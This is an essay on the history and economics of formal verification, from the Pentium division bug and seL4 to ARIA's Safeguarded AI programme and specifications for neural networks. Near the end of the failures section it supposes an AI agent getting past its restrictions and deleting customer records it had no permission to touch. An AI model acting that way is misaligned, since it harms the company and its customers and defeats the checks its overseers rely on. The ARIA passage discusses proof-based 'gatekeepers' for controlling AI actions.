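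IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, which means roughly that the group of servers behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. As they understood it, linearizability didn't include protection against repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues thought users would expect that protection. The developers added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Both sides were experts and used a standard term in their field, yet they disagreed about what a correct system should do.

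The other error was a plain mistake in an example program for Chapar. In the example, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check was meant to test whether the photo was there, but it tested for the post instead. Since the check ran only if the post was there, it could never fail.

Neither error made the running servers return wrong answers, but some of the eleven bugs in the connecting code did. Most of the eleven came from mistaken assumptions about the system's surroundings, which a proof also has to describe. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of a request. Chapar used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated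 message could overwrite newer data with older data.

Goldweber and colleagues later tested the specifications of six other verified systems and found ten errors, at least one in each system, all of which the developers confirmed. The specification for Amazon's encryption library would have accepted a function that encrypted every message as a single zero byte. The real code appeared to be correct, and nobody disputes that someone with the key should be able to recover the message. The developers had not carried the conditions on the inner functions over to the outer ones.

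The errors in QBFT's specification were harder to see. QBFT is a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification's description of attackers wrongly stopped them from forwarding some signatures they had received, and wrongly let them use signatures from honest computers that they had never received. The two errors cancelled out, so the safety proof succeeded. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first, the proof failed.

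At least one such error reached users. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance discovered that a verified program it had deployed allowed double spending. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to part of the specification being vacuous, meaning it placed no real restriction on the program.

Developers usually check specifications by reading them, but this is unreliable even when they are looking for weaknesses. Silva and colleagues examined 218 small programs whose specifications people had labelled strong or weak, and showed that 20 of the labels were wrong. In 19 of those cases, people had labelled a weak specification strong.

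*MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that can help check specifications by making small changes to a verified program and running the verifier again. If the changed program still passes but gives a different answer, the specification allows both answers, and someone has to decide whether that was intended. Under Silva and colleagues' definition, the seL4 scheduler specification would count as weak because it deliberately allows several choices, while a specification that requires one wrong answer would count as strong.

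### Agreement before the proof

In most of the successful projects, people had agreed on what counted as correct before the proof began, for reasons unrelated to verification. Programs needed to give the same results on chips from different manufacturers, and browsers needed to exchange encrypted messages with servers they had never contacted. IEEE 754 dates from 1985 and the first C standard from 1989, years before anyone proved CompCert correct. The effort spent on the verification projects therefore doesn't include the work of reaching agreement, which makes their specifications look easier to produce than they were.

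The seL4 team had no such agreement to rely on when it worked on timing leaks. A program can sometimes learn another program's secrets by timing its own memory accesses, because the two share fast temporary storage inside the processor. To prove that the kernel prevents this, the team needed to know what the hardware guarantees about timing. But as Sison explains, the traditional interface between hardware and software leaves out how fast the hardware works.

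The researchers had to propose a new interface. It requires the processor either to give each program its own share of this storage or to clear the storage when switching programs. Every switch must also end at a predictable time. None of the common processors they examined fully met these requirements. All of them lacked instructions for clearing some of the storage inside the processor core, and none had a built-in way to wait until a predictable time. The researchers first called for the new interface in 2018. They have since developed a processor design that supports it with ETH Zürich, and are still working on the kernel proof. An AI system may need even more of this groundwork if its users don't agree on what it should do.

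## Did costly failures lead to formal verification, and will AI failures do the same?

Intel is the usual example of a company that took up formal verification after an expensive mistake, and the evidence mostly supports that account. Famous software failures had weaker effects, and several well-known verification projects began without a failure prompting them.

### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, used a form of long division that produced two binary digits at a time. At each step, it used rough values of the divisor d and the current remainder p to look up a quotient digit q between −2 and 2. It then subtracted q × d from the remainder and multiplied the result by four. The method works only if every lookup satisfies one condition:

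```
|p/d − q| ≤ 2/3
```

Suppose p/d is 2.6. The digit 2 leaves 0.6, and multiplying by four gives 2.4, which the next step can handle. Five entries in the Pentium's table held 0 instead of 2. The digit 0 leaves 2.6, and multiplying by four gives 10.4, which is too large for later digits to correct.

Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy the five entries onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which draws on a microscope examination of the table on the chip, argues that Intel had made a mathematical mistake about the table's upper edge. The mistake left out 16 entries, but by luck the divider could never reach 11 of them. The chip had a circuit to test the table, but it checked only that the table held the values the designers intended.

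Intel's own testers found the problem in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October, Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. The trade press reported the bug on 7 November. Intel offered replacements only to customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy, and CNN covered the resulting anger on 22 November. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

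Only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, and Intel calculated that a typical user would see an error once every 27,000 years. But anyone could type in a failing division and get the same wrong answer every time, which made the bug hard to dismiss. An earlier Intel chip, the 386, sometimes multiplied wrongly at particular temperatures and voltages. Intel sold the faulty chips for use with 16-bit software only, and the public soon forgot about them.

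### What Intel verified afterwards

According to McLellan's second-hand account in *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), Intel's managers responded, "don't ever let this happen again", and the company began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit in 1996. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* describes the later steps. A one-off research project verified the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro. On the Pentium 4, a group inside the product team did the work and maintained the proofs as the design changed. The group found more than 100 bugs, and the engineers believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One of the bugs affected about one multiplication in 5 × 10²⁰.

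The Core 2 team extended the proofs to almost all the circuits that do calculations and tested them less. The Core i7 team then spent about 20 person-years on verification. Three bugs in its part of the chip still reached silicon, fewer than in any other part. One came from an incomplete specification, and one from logic the team hadn't verified yet. In the third, the circuit correctly followed a protocol that was wrong.

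There is strong evidence that the division bug caused much of this. Bar Kama and Kaivola, who both worked at Intel, date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to 1994. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel* (Harrison, 2006) gives two reasons for concentrating on floating-point. One is "We don't want another FDIV!", FDIV being the division instruction, and the other is that IEEE 754 already defined most of the correct answers. But Harrison also describes pressures that would have existed without the bug. Each generation of processors was about four times as complex as the last and had about four times as many design bugs, and growing sales made a recall more expensive. The bug probably had more effect on where and when Intel started using proofs than on whether it ever would.

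Intel's rival AMD may also have reacted to the Pentium bug. In March 1996, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann proved in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* that the division algorithm of AMD's K5 chip returns the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for all ordinary numbers the chip can store. AMD's advertisements had made fun of the bug, so the company had an obvious interest in getting division right. The timing fits, but it is much weaker evidence than the Intel engineers' own statements.

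The effect was also largely confined to designs similar to the one that had failed. Long after proofs had become routine for Intel's arithmetic, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues asked in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022) why adoption was still low, and described a special effort to spread the method in Intel's graphics group.

Intel had a second shock in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early, and Spectre let attackers recover secrets from the traces left by wrong predictions. The affected chips met their specifications, as McLellan points out, so Intel had to define a new property to prove before it could use formal methods again. About a tenth of the roughly 2,000 internal operations that Bar Kama and Kaivola examined had no fully defined result. For each operation, they had the tool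 list every piece of data that could influence the output, and they looked for data that should not have been on the list. The check took six to eight weeks, and 2.2% of the operations failed it.

### Ariane 5, Therac-25, Heartbleed and the DAO

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Harrison (2012) puts the value of the rocket and its cargo at $500 million. The software had tried to convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number small.

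Formal methods did follow the explosion. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, helped analyse the flight software by abstract interpretation, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value a variable can take. If that range fits in 16 bits, the conversion can't overflow. One of the researchers, Alain Deutsch, later co-founded PolySpace to sell such tools. Another French group built Astrée, which Airbus used to prove its flight-control software free of run-time errors. The explosion is closely linked to the first analysis but less closely to Airbus's work, because the theory dates from the 1970s and Airbus had good reasons of its own to use it.

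The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. In some cases, the operator had corrected the settings so quickly that different parts of the program acted on different settings. In another, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and zero caused the program to skip a safety check. The manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models. To repair the machine, it changed the software and added an independent hardware shutdown. Later standards for medical software focused on risk analysis and a documented development process, and they don't require proofs. In the 1990s, Jonathan Jacky, who had written about the accidents, produced a formal specification for the controls of a radiation machine at the University of Washington, but the industry as a whole did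 not adopt the practice.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web relied on. A computer could send a server a short message, claim a length of up to 64 kilobytes, and ask for the message back. OpenSSL never compared the claimed length with the real one, so it also returned whatever came next in memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. The first responses were emergency patches, new funding and cleaned-up copies of the code.

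Some verification followed Heartbleed. In 2015, after a run of security problems in similar software, Amazon released s2n, a much smaller alternative to OpenSSL, and later had parts of it verified. Mozilla's Firefox browser adopted code from HACL*, a verified cryptography library. Heartbleed plausibly contributed to both decisions, but it was only one of several serious flaws at the time, and it did not lead users to abandon OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that miTLS, a verified alternative begun before Heartbleed, found few users partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting. The article adds that everyone who uses such a library would benefit from a proof, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost.

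The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from it, worth over $50 million at the time. The relevant part of the program worked in this order:

1. Check the caller's balance.
2. Send the caller that amount.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

Sending the money also ran the recipient's code. The attacker's code requested another withdrawal before the third step, so the check passed again. A caller with a balance of 10 could withdraw 10 repeatedly. Swapping the last two steps would have prevented the theft, which violated an easily stated rule: nobody may withdraw more than their balance.

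Within months of the DAO theft, researchers from Microsoft and Inria published a method for verifying Ethereum programs and cited the theft as motivation. Others wrote mathematical definitions of the machine that runs these programs, and companies began selling verification to their developers. After Intel's, this is the clearest case of a failure leading to verification. Still, developers would probably have turned to verification eventually even without the theft, because these programs are short, hold a lot of money and are hard to change after release.

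### Proofs without disasters, and disasters without proofs

Amazon Web Services began checking models of its system designs in 2011, though no public disaster had prompted it to. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Amazon's engineers found a bug in the database DynamoDB that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The engineers also liked being able to try bolder optimisations, since they could now check them. At Airbus, the verified compiler CompCert cut the worst-case running time of some software by 12%. This was possible even though CompCert's code is slower than fully optimised code, because developers of flight software often switch most optimisation off.

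The builders of Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, used proofs to prevent collisions, although no earlier collision had prompted them to. The seL4 project began as research rather than as a response to an accident. Bernardi and colleagues suggest why such cases attract less attention: when engineers fix a bug before release, there is hardly any measurable consequence. The historical record therefore probably overstates the importance of disasters.

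Deaths alone have often not been enough to bring about formal verification. In 1991, a rounding error put the clock of an American Patriot missile system out by about 0.34 seconds after 100 hours of operation. An incoming Scud missile travels about 500 metres in that time, and the Patriot failed to intercept one that killed 28 soldiers. In 1992, problems with London's ambulance system led to an estimated 20 to 30 casualties. In 2021, faulty routing software at the telecoms company Orange put French emergency numbers out of action for seven hours and indirectly caused five deaths. None of these failures is known for leading to a major verification programme.

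A proof might not have helped in every case. In 2018, British officials estimated that 135 to 270 women may have had their lives shortened because they missed a final invitation to breast cancer screening. Investigators traced the problem to a mismatch between how the service's specifications and the computer system defined age. The code could have matched the system's own definition, so proving that it did might not have revealed the problem.

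### Why did software become reliable without proof?

Tony Hoare, who helped found the field of program proof, asked in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) why proof had turned out to be less necessary than expected. He recalled predictions from the 1970s that unreliability would severely limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code. Of several thousand deaths linked to computers, only about ten came from software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses.

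Hoare credited strict reviews, thorough testing, fixes for bugs that users found, and over-engineering. Telephone software, for example, regularly checked its own records and reset suspicious ones, which could lengthen the time between crashes from hours to months. Research on proofs had helped indirectly, through better-structured programming languages and automatic checks on data types.

Part of the answer concerns the bugs that remain, which Hoare compared to mosquitoes because some bite at once while the rest hardly ever do. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so fixing the bugs on well-used paths makes a program reliable even if it still contains an enormous number of others. If users report 100 new bugs a year, and each is expected to occur only once in 5,000 years, the program contains roughly half a million such bugs. *Software quality* (2018) asked Hoare's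 question again 22 years later, when systems were far larger and few developers used formal methods.

But Hoare's explanation holds only if nobody is looking for the rare bugs. Heartbleed required a message that no legitimate program would send, so ordinary use would never have exposed it. Attackers search for such cases, and AI has made the search much easier.

### What a failure needed to lead to proofs

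The five failures suggest that costly failures led to formal verification only when the maker bore the loss, engineers traced the defect, someone could state the violated property, and a suitable method existed.

| Failure | Loss fell on the maker | Traceable defect | Property easy to state | Method ready | Evidence that it led to proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium, 1994 | Yes: $475 million | Yes: five table entries | Yes: correct rounding | Partly: research tools existed | Strong |
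| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes: the European launch programme | Yes: one conversion | Yes: the number must fit | Yes: abstract interpretation | Good for the rocket, weaker for Airbus |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Partly: patients suffered most | Yes, but only after several accidents | Partly: limits on dose | Hardly: few tools handled such code | Weak |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | No: mostly users | Yes: one missing check | Yes: stay inside the message | Partly: small components only | Moderate |
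| DAO, 2016 | Partly: investors and Ethereum's reputation | Yes: two steps in the wrong order | Yes: no overdrawing | Yes: the programs were short | Strong |

Five famous cases can't establish a rule, and the table fits them partly because it was built from them. The first condition also needs adjusting, because OpenSSL's maintainers lost little money through Heartbleed, and the proofs came from companies such as Amazon that could lose a great deal from the next flaw. It seems enough for a failure to frighten someone who can pay for a proof.

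The difficulty of repairing a flaw probably matters too. Intel could not change the Pentium's division table after sale, and the DAO's investors could not simply correct its program. The division bug also showed Intel how useful it was to be able to patch a processor's internal instructions. The Pentium Pro could load a patch of up to 60 of them each time it started, and Intel has since used such patches against problems including Spectre. The bug therefore encouraged the use of proofs, but it also made some later failures easier to fix without them.

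### Software flaws found by AI

The strongest pressure from AI so far falls on ordinary software. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026 and confirmed 1,726. These were probably not a random sample, so the confirmation rate of about 91% may not hold for the rest. The model also rated some flaws too severely: of eight published flaws that it rated critical, only one kept that rating.

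Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's explanation is that there are too few people to check the findings. In a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix.

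This situation favours proofs, because a proof of memory safety removes a whole class of flaws, while a patch usually removes one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Memory safety is easy to state, and methods for proving it exist, at least for small programs. But the losses still fall mainly on users, as they did with Heartbleed. Rewriting code in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors automatically, would often be easier than proving the old code correct.

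Hurried patching can cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody has shown that an AI system caused the outages, so they are poor evidence that models need verifying. They do give operators a reason to want software that needs fewer urgent patches.

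### Failures of AI systems themselves

Waymo's driverless cars are a better test, because the company both makes the driving system and runs the fleet. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reported that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

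The loss clearly fell on the maker, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The rule "never enter a closed road" is hard to turn into a specification, because someone has to define a closed road in terms of cones, signs and parked police cars as they appear in camera images. Engineers could prove that a route planner never uses a road on its list of closures, but that would verify ordinary software. It wouldn't help if the learned part of the system failed to notice a closure.

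Waymo can also defend its record with statistics. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Intel argued in 1994 that its chip rarely divided wrongly, but that defence failed, largely because customers could buy chips that always divided correctly. No driver is perfect, so regulators may accept a low crash rate from driverless cars.

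When a model misbehaves, its developer can usually retrain it, filter its outputs or restrict where it operates, often within days. These fixes don't guarantee how the model will behave on untested inputs, but they are available now, apply to models of any size and don't require stating the violated property precisely. For the developer, an AI failure is therefore more like a faulty instruction that Intel could patch than a flaw in millions of chips it had already sold.

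Liability could strengthen the incentive. Hoare observed that error rates fall sharply in every industry when the cost of errors moves from the customer back to the maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving negligence. But a company facing such claims can also respond with more testing, insurance or a recall. It will choose a proof only where the proof is cheaper or where courts, insurers or regulators count it in the company's favor.

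The AI failure most likely to lead to proofs may be an agent getting past its restrictions because of a bug in ordinary code. If a company's agent deleted customer records it had no permission to touch, the company would bear much of the loss, engineers could trace the faulty permission check, and the rule the agent broke would be easy to write down. Engineers have already proved that some kernels and authorisation systems enforce such rules. They would probably respond by verifying the restrictions around the agent more thoroughly and retraining the model, which would remain unverified.

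## Who paid for the landmark projects, and who pays now?

Governments paid for much of the early work on formal verification, and later for seL4 and CompCert. Companies such as Intel and Amazon mostly paid to verify their own products. In the early American programme, the government defined a standard for proofs but didn't require anyone to buy the results.

### The Orange Book and the VAX kernel

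In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once, which was a problem for armed forces whose users had different security clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 panel's estimate that the lack of secure shared computers cost the US Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme built around the security kernel, a small core that would check every attempt to access data.

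The Air Force's funding collapsed in 1976, and ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, kept the work going. In the late 1970s, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), the Pentagon decided that instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would write criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies chose to develop. It published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983.

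The Orange Book ranked systems from D, the lowest class, to A1. A C2 system needed ordinary access controls and a record of who had done what. An A1 system's developers also had to use an approved verification tool to show that the design obeyed a formal model of security. In the usual model, users couldn't read files above their clearance, and programs couldn't copy secrets into files that less trusted users could read.

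A1 did not require a proof that the code followed the design. The Pentagon had planned a higher class, A2, that would have required one, but never added it. On one successful project of about 4,000 lines, highly trained specialists had verified two to six lines per working day. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Boyer and Moore, who had built a well-known theorem prover, called separating design proofs from code a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, another researcher, defended design proofs, arguing that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong.

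The computer company DEC started planning an A1 security kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. It had a prototype by 1984 and began full field tests with outside users in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 statements, so proving its code at two to six lines a day would have taken very roughly 40 to 110 person-years. The developers never finished even the formal description of the design, but they were confident the kernel would get an A1 rating.

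DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that too few customers would buy it. The intended hardware was nearly obsolete, the kernel didn't support Ethernet networks, and many customers were replacing shared computers with workstations. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies.

Honeywell finished an A1 system, SCOMP, but sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, the class below. Honeywell dropped the formal work. Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product. Four were at A1 and 32 were at C2, a lower class.

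Government agencies often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Evaluation took years, so A1 products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Agencies bought cheaper alternatives, and the low sales pushed prices up further. The government had told companies how to earn an A1 rating, but its 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use evaluated systems only at the C2 level, which gave them no strong reason to pay for A1.

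### Public money for seL4 and CompCert

NICTA, which ran the seL4 project, was publicly funded. Comms Business reported in *Open Kernel Labs and NICTA to deliver verified Microvisor* that researchers from NICTA and the University of New South Wales had worked on the kernel for four years. NICTA planned to pass the results to OK Labs, a company that sold similar software for mobile phones.

CompCert came from Inria, also a public institute. Researchers can use it for free, and since 2014 the company AbsInt has sold licences and support to commercial users. Leroy had described the verified compiler in print five years earlier. CompCert remains a research project at Inria, so commercial sales have added to public funding without replacing it.

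In 2021, the Australian science agency CSIRO, which had absorbed NICTA, broke up the seL4 research group as it moved towards new priorities, including AI. A spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that was now well supported elsewhere, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. The University of New South Wales then provided funding, but by that time the group had lost more than half its members in a year, as iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported.

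The seL4 team helped set up a foundation in 2020 to fund and steer the kernel, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* (2020). SoS-VO's *Project Will Make sel4 Cyber Security Technology Usable* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also agreed to pay for further development. A developer wrote on the seL4 mailing list that anyone who wants a new verified feature outside the team's plans needs to bring enough money to make it worthwhile.

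### HACMS: paying attackers to test the proofs

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards write that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, because the two projects gave the agency some confidence that the programme could succeed. All three managed HACMS, so they had an interest in presenting it well.

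For each pair of vehicles, the researchers developed their methods on one with an open design, and a manufacturer's engineers then applied them to one with a restricted design. The open aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

DARPA also hired a red team, led by Draper Laboratory, to attack the vehicles at the start of the program and after each of its three 18-month phases. The attackers typically had six weeks and access to all the source code and the design documents. They could not tamper with the hardware, and the researchers assumed it worked correctly.

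The red team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They could also have crashed the original helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the seL4 team.

In the first phase, the researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software, partly using a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter was memory safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that valid messages reaching it would eventually take effect. The red team failed to break into the quadcopter.

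By the second phase, the quadcopter and the helicopter used seL4 to separate their critical software from a Linux system running a camera. DARPA gave the red team full control of Linux from the start. The team attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing mission software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. This let them split the software into parts that could communicate only through narrow channels, though the move added no security by itself. They then rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software on Linux, expecting it to have vulnerabilities. In February 2017, the helicopter flew safely with a pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus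 from a USB stick attacked its mission computer.

The red team's own report is more critical. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the final vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important attacks, but it also lists remaining weaknesses:

- One aircraft could violate its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, because the specification didn't match what people intended.
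- Attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.
- Some users who weren't experts thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.
- The vehicles had communications vulnerabilities, many of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early on.

Fisher and colleagues say the helicopter's geofencing software was proved functionally correct. This is compatible with Draper's finding, since a functional correctness proof can't show that the specification puts the boundary in the right place. HACMS is good evidence that a verified kernel can isolate a compromised component, but weaker evidence that a whole vehicle is secure.

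In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the success of HACMS with leading Congress to tell the Pentagon, in a later defence act, to study the programme's methods. DARPA says that the tools are publicly available and have reached parts of government and industry. Fisher and colleagues had hoped for wider change, with military contracts requiring proofs so that contractors would build up the skills and reuse them in products such as insulin pumps.

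### What public money bought

Companies have usually paid for proofs that helped a product they were about to sell. Fisher and colleagues report, for example, that Facebook's tool Infer checks a proposed change to the company's code in less than ten minutes, so programmers can fix problems before the change goes in. To run that fast, it proves only weak properties, such as the absence of null pointer errors.

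Public funders could support work that had no product yet. Companies can also fund long-term work, as Intel did when it developed its methods over several generations of processors, but Intel could sell each generation. DEC, by contrast, spent nine years on the VAX kernel without selling a copy.

Public money also paid for tools that competitors could share. Nearly half of the work behind seL4's proof went into such tools. A company that funded them alone would have to share the benefit with its rivals. Training has the same problem, since a newly trained expert can leave. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

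Governments have wasted some of this advantage. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's evaluators made developers move approved verification tools to Multics, an ageing shared computer system. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Steve Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security work, complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that the people who should have been promoting these tools were killing them. Public funding can also end abruptly, as it did for the Air Force programme and for seL4's researchers.

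### ARIA changes its plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets the AI act only when there is proof that its actions meet an agreed specification. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal of the same year set out a similar approach.

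In May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's director, Ammann, announced two changes. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own AI models to building proof tools, because AI had improved faster than ARIA expected. It also now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because it concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

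The first change makes sense if general-purpose models will soon write proofs better than anything ARIA could train. The second is a larger retreat. A gatekeeper, like an A1 system, is useful only if someone has a reason to adopt it. ARIA could fund the technology but could not make AI companies use it, whereas secure software already has willing users.

The new tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. ARIA wants a shared database that can require a valid proof for each new entry, and better ways for people to review specifications. It still aims to verify learned systems, partly by having AI search for certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees, for example, that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but a small trusted program could check it.

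Ammann acknowledges that the benefits depend partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are. The programme is due to end in 2027.

### The Pentagon tries again

In its report on the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for a strategy to move DARPA's research on formal methods into everyday use. Shull (2026) quotes the report in *Provable Security*, a presentation on the Pentagon's response, and counts more than 20 cases in which military programmes have taken up DARPA's technology. DARPA is also running pilot projects from 2025 to 2028 to collect evidence on costs and benefits, and it funds companies to test whether the methods make commercial sense.

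The draft strategy sets out five levels. A contractor might start by supplying an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture, then add a certificate of memory safety, and at the top level supply a full specification with proofs of security. The levels resemble the Orange Book's classes, but contractors could begin with cheaper methods and the Pentagon could write each deliverable into a contract. Shull still lists the lack of policies that reward adoption among the main obstacles. The upper levels could be as neglected as A1 unless programme managers have a reason to ask for them.

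### WireGuard and private money

RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology is paying for a smaller test, which Galois' *High Voltage* describes. The goal is to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. These lines handle the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, and are already part of the Linux kernel. Galois will attempt the proof in Rocq and the start-up Math, Inc. will attempt it in Lean, both with help from AI.

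The project is trying to verify existing code, although one of the main lessons Fisher and colleagues drew from earlier work was to avoid doing so. The seL4 team could redesign its kernel when a proof got stuck, but this project's developers can't redesign WireGuard. Success would therefore be good evidence that AI has made existing code easier to verify, although 1,200 lines is a small target. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to publish what blocked it.

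AI companies have spent their own money on models that prove mathematical theorems, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post, names Axiom, Harmonic, Theorem and Math, Inc. among the younger organisations working with AI and formal methods. It warns that skill in mathematics may not carry over neatly to security. Mathematicians tend to want deep proofs from few assumptions, while proofs about software are often shallow but involve many specific details.

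The post says that several philanthropic organisations have asked its author how to fund formal methods against AI-assisted hacking. It recommends international fellowships, short courses and engineers placed in organisations that need help. Adam Chlipala, a professor who works on verified software, replied that individual American university groups probably train more people well for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined. Chlipala was also inviting funders to contact him, but the history of seL4 and CompCert supports the case for long-lived research groups.

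These funders are paying for different kinds of proof:

| Funder | What it pays for | What the proofs are about |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Proof tools and applications, starting with cybersecurity | Mostly conventional software and AI-written code, with some work on trained models |
| Pentagon and DARPA | Pilot projects and wider adoption | Conventional software and hardware |
| RAND's centre | The WireGuard proof | Conventional software |
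| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Development of seL4 | Conventional software |
| AI companies and start-up investors | AI that writes proofs | Mostly mathematics so far, with growing interest in conventional and AI-written code |

Only ARIA's programme explicitly includes proofs about trained models, and they are not its first priority. Funders may prefer problems that look solvable. They can ask a contractor to prove that WireGuard follows its published protocol, but for most of what a chatbot does, nobody has written down a property to prove.

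## Can a specification be written for a trained model?

Researchers can write exact specifications for trained models, but mostly for narrow properties. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the usual form, a pair of conditions. One describes a set of inputs, and the other describes what the network must output for all of them. It is hard to find conditions that capture the job people want the network to do.

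### Local robustness

For image classifiers, researchers often choose local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same near a chosen input. For an input x and a distance ε, the condition is

```
for every x′:   if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,   then   class(x′) = class(x)
```

The distance is usually the largest change to any single input value. If x is a greyscale image with pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the property covers every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.05.

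Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that interest in this property grew when researchers found that even very accurate networks can give a different answer when the input changes too little for a person to notice. Stating the property doesn't require defining a pedestrian or a handwritten 7, because it doesn't refer to what the picture shows.

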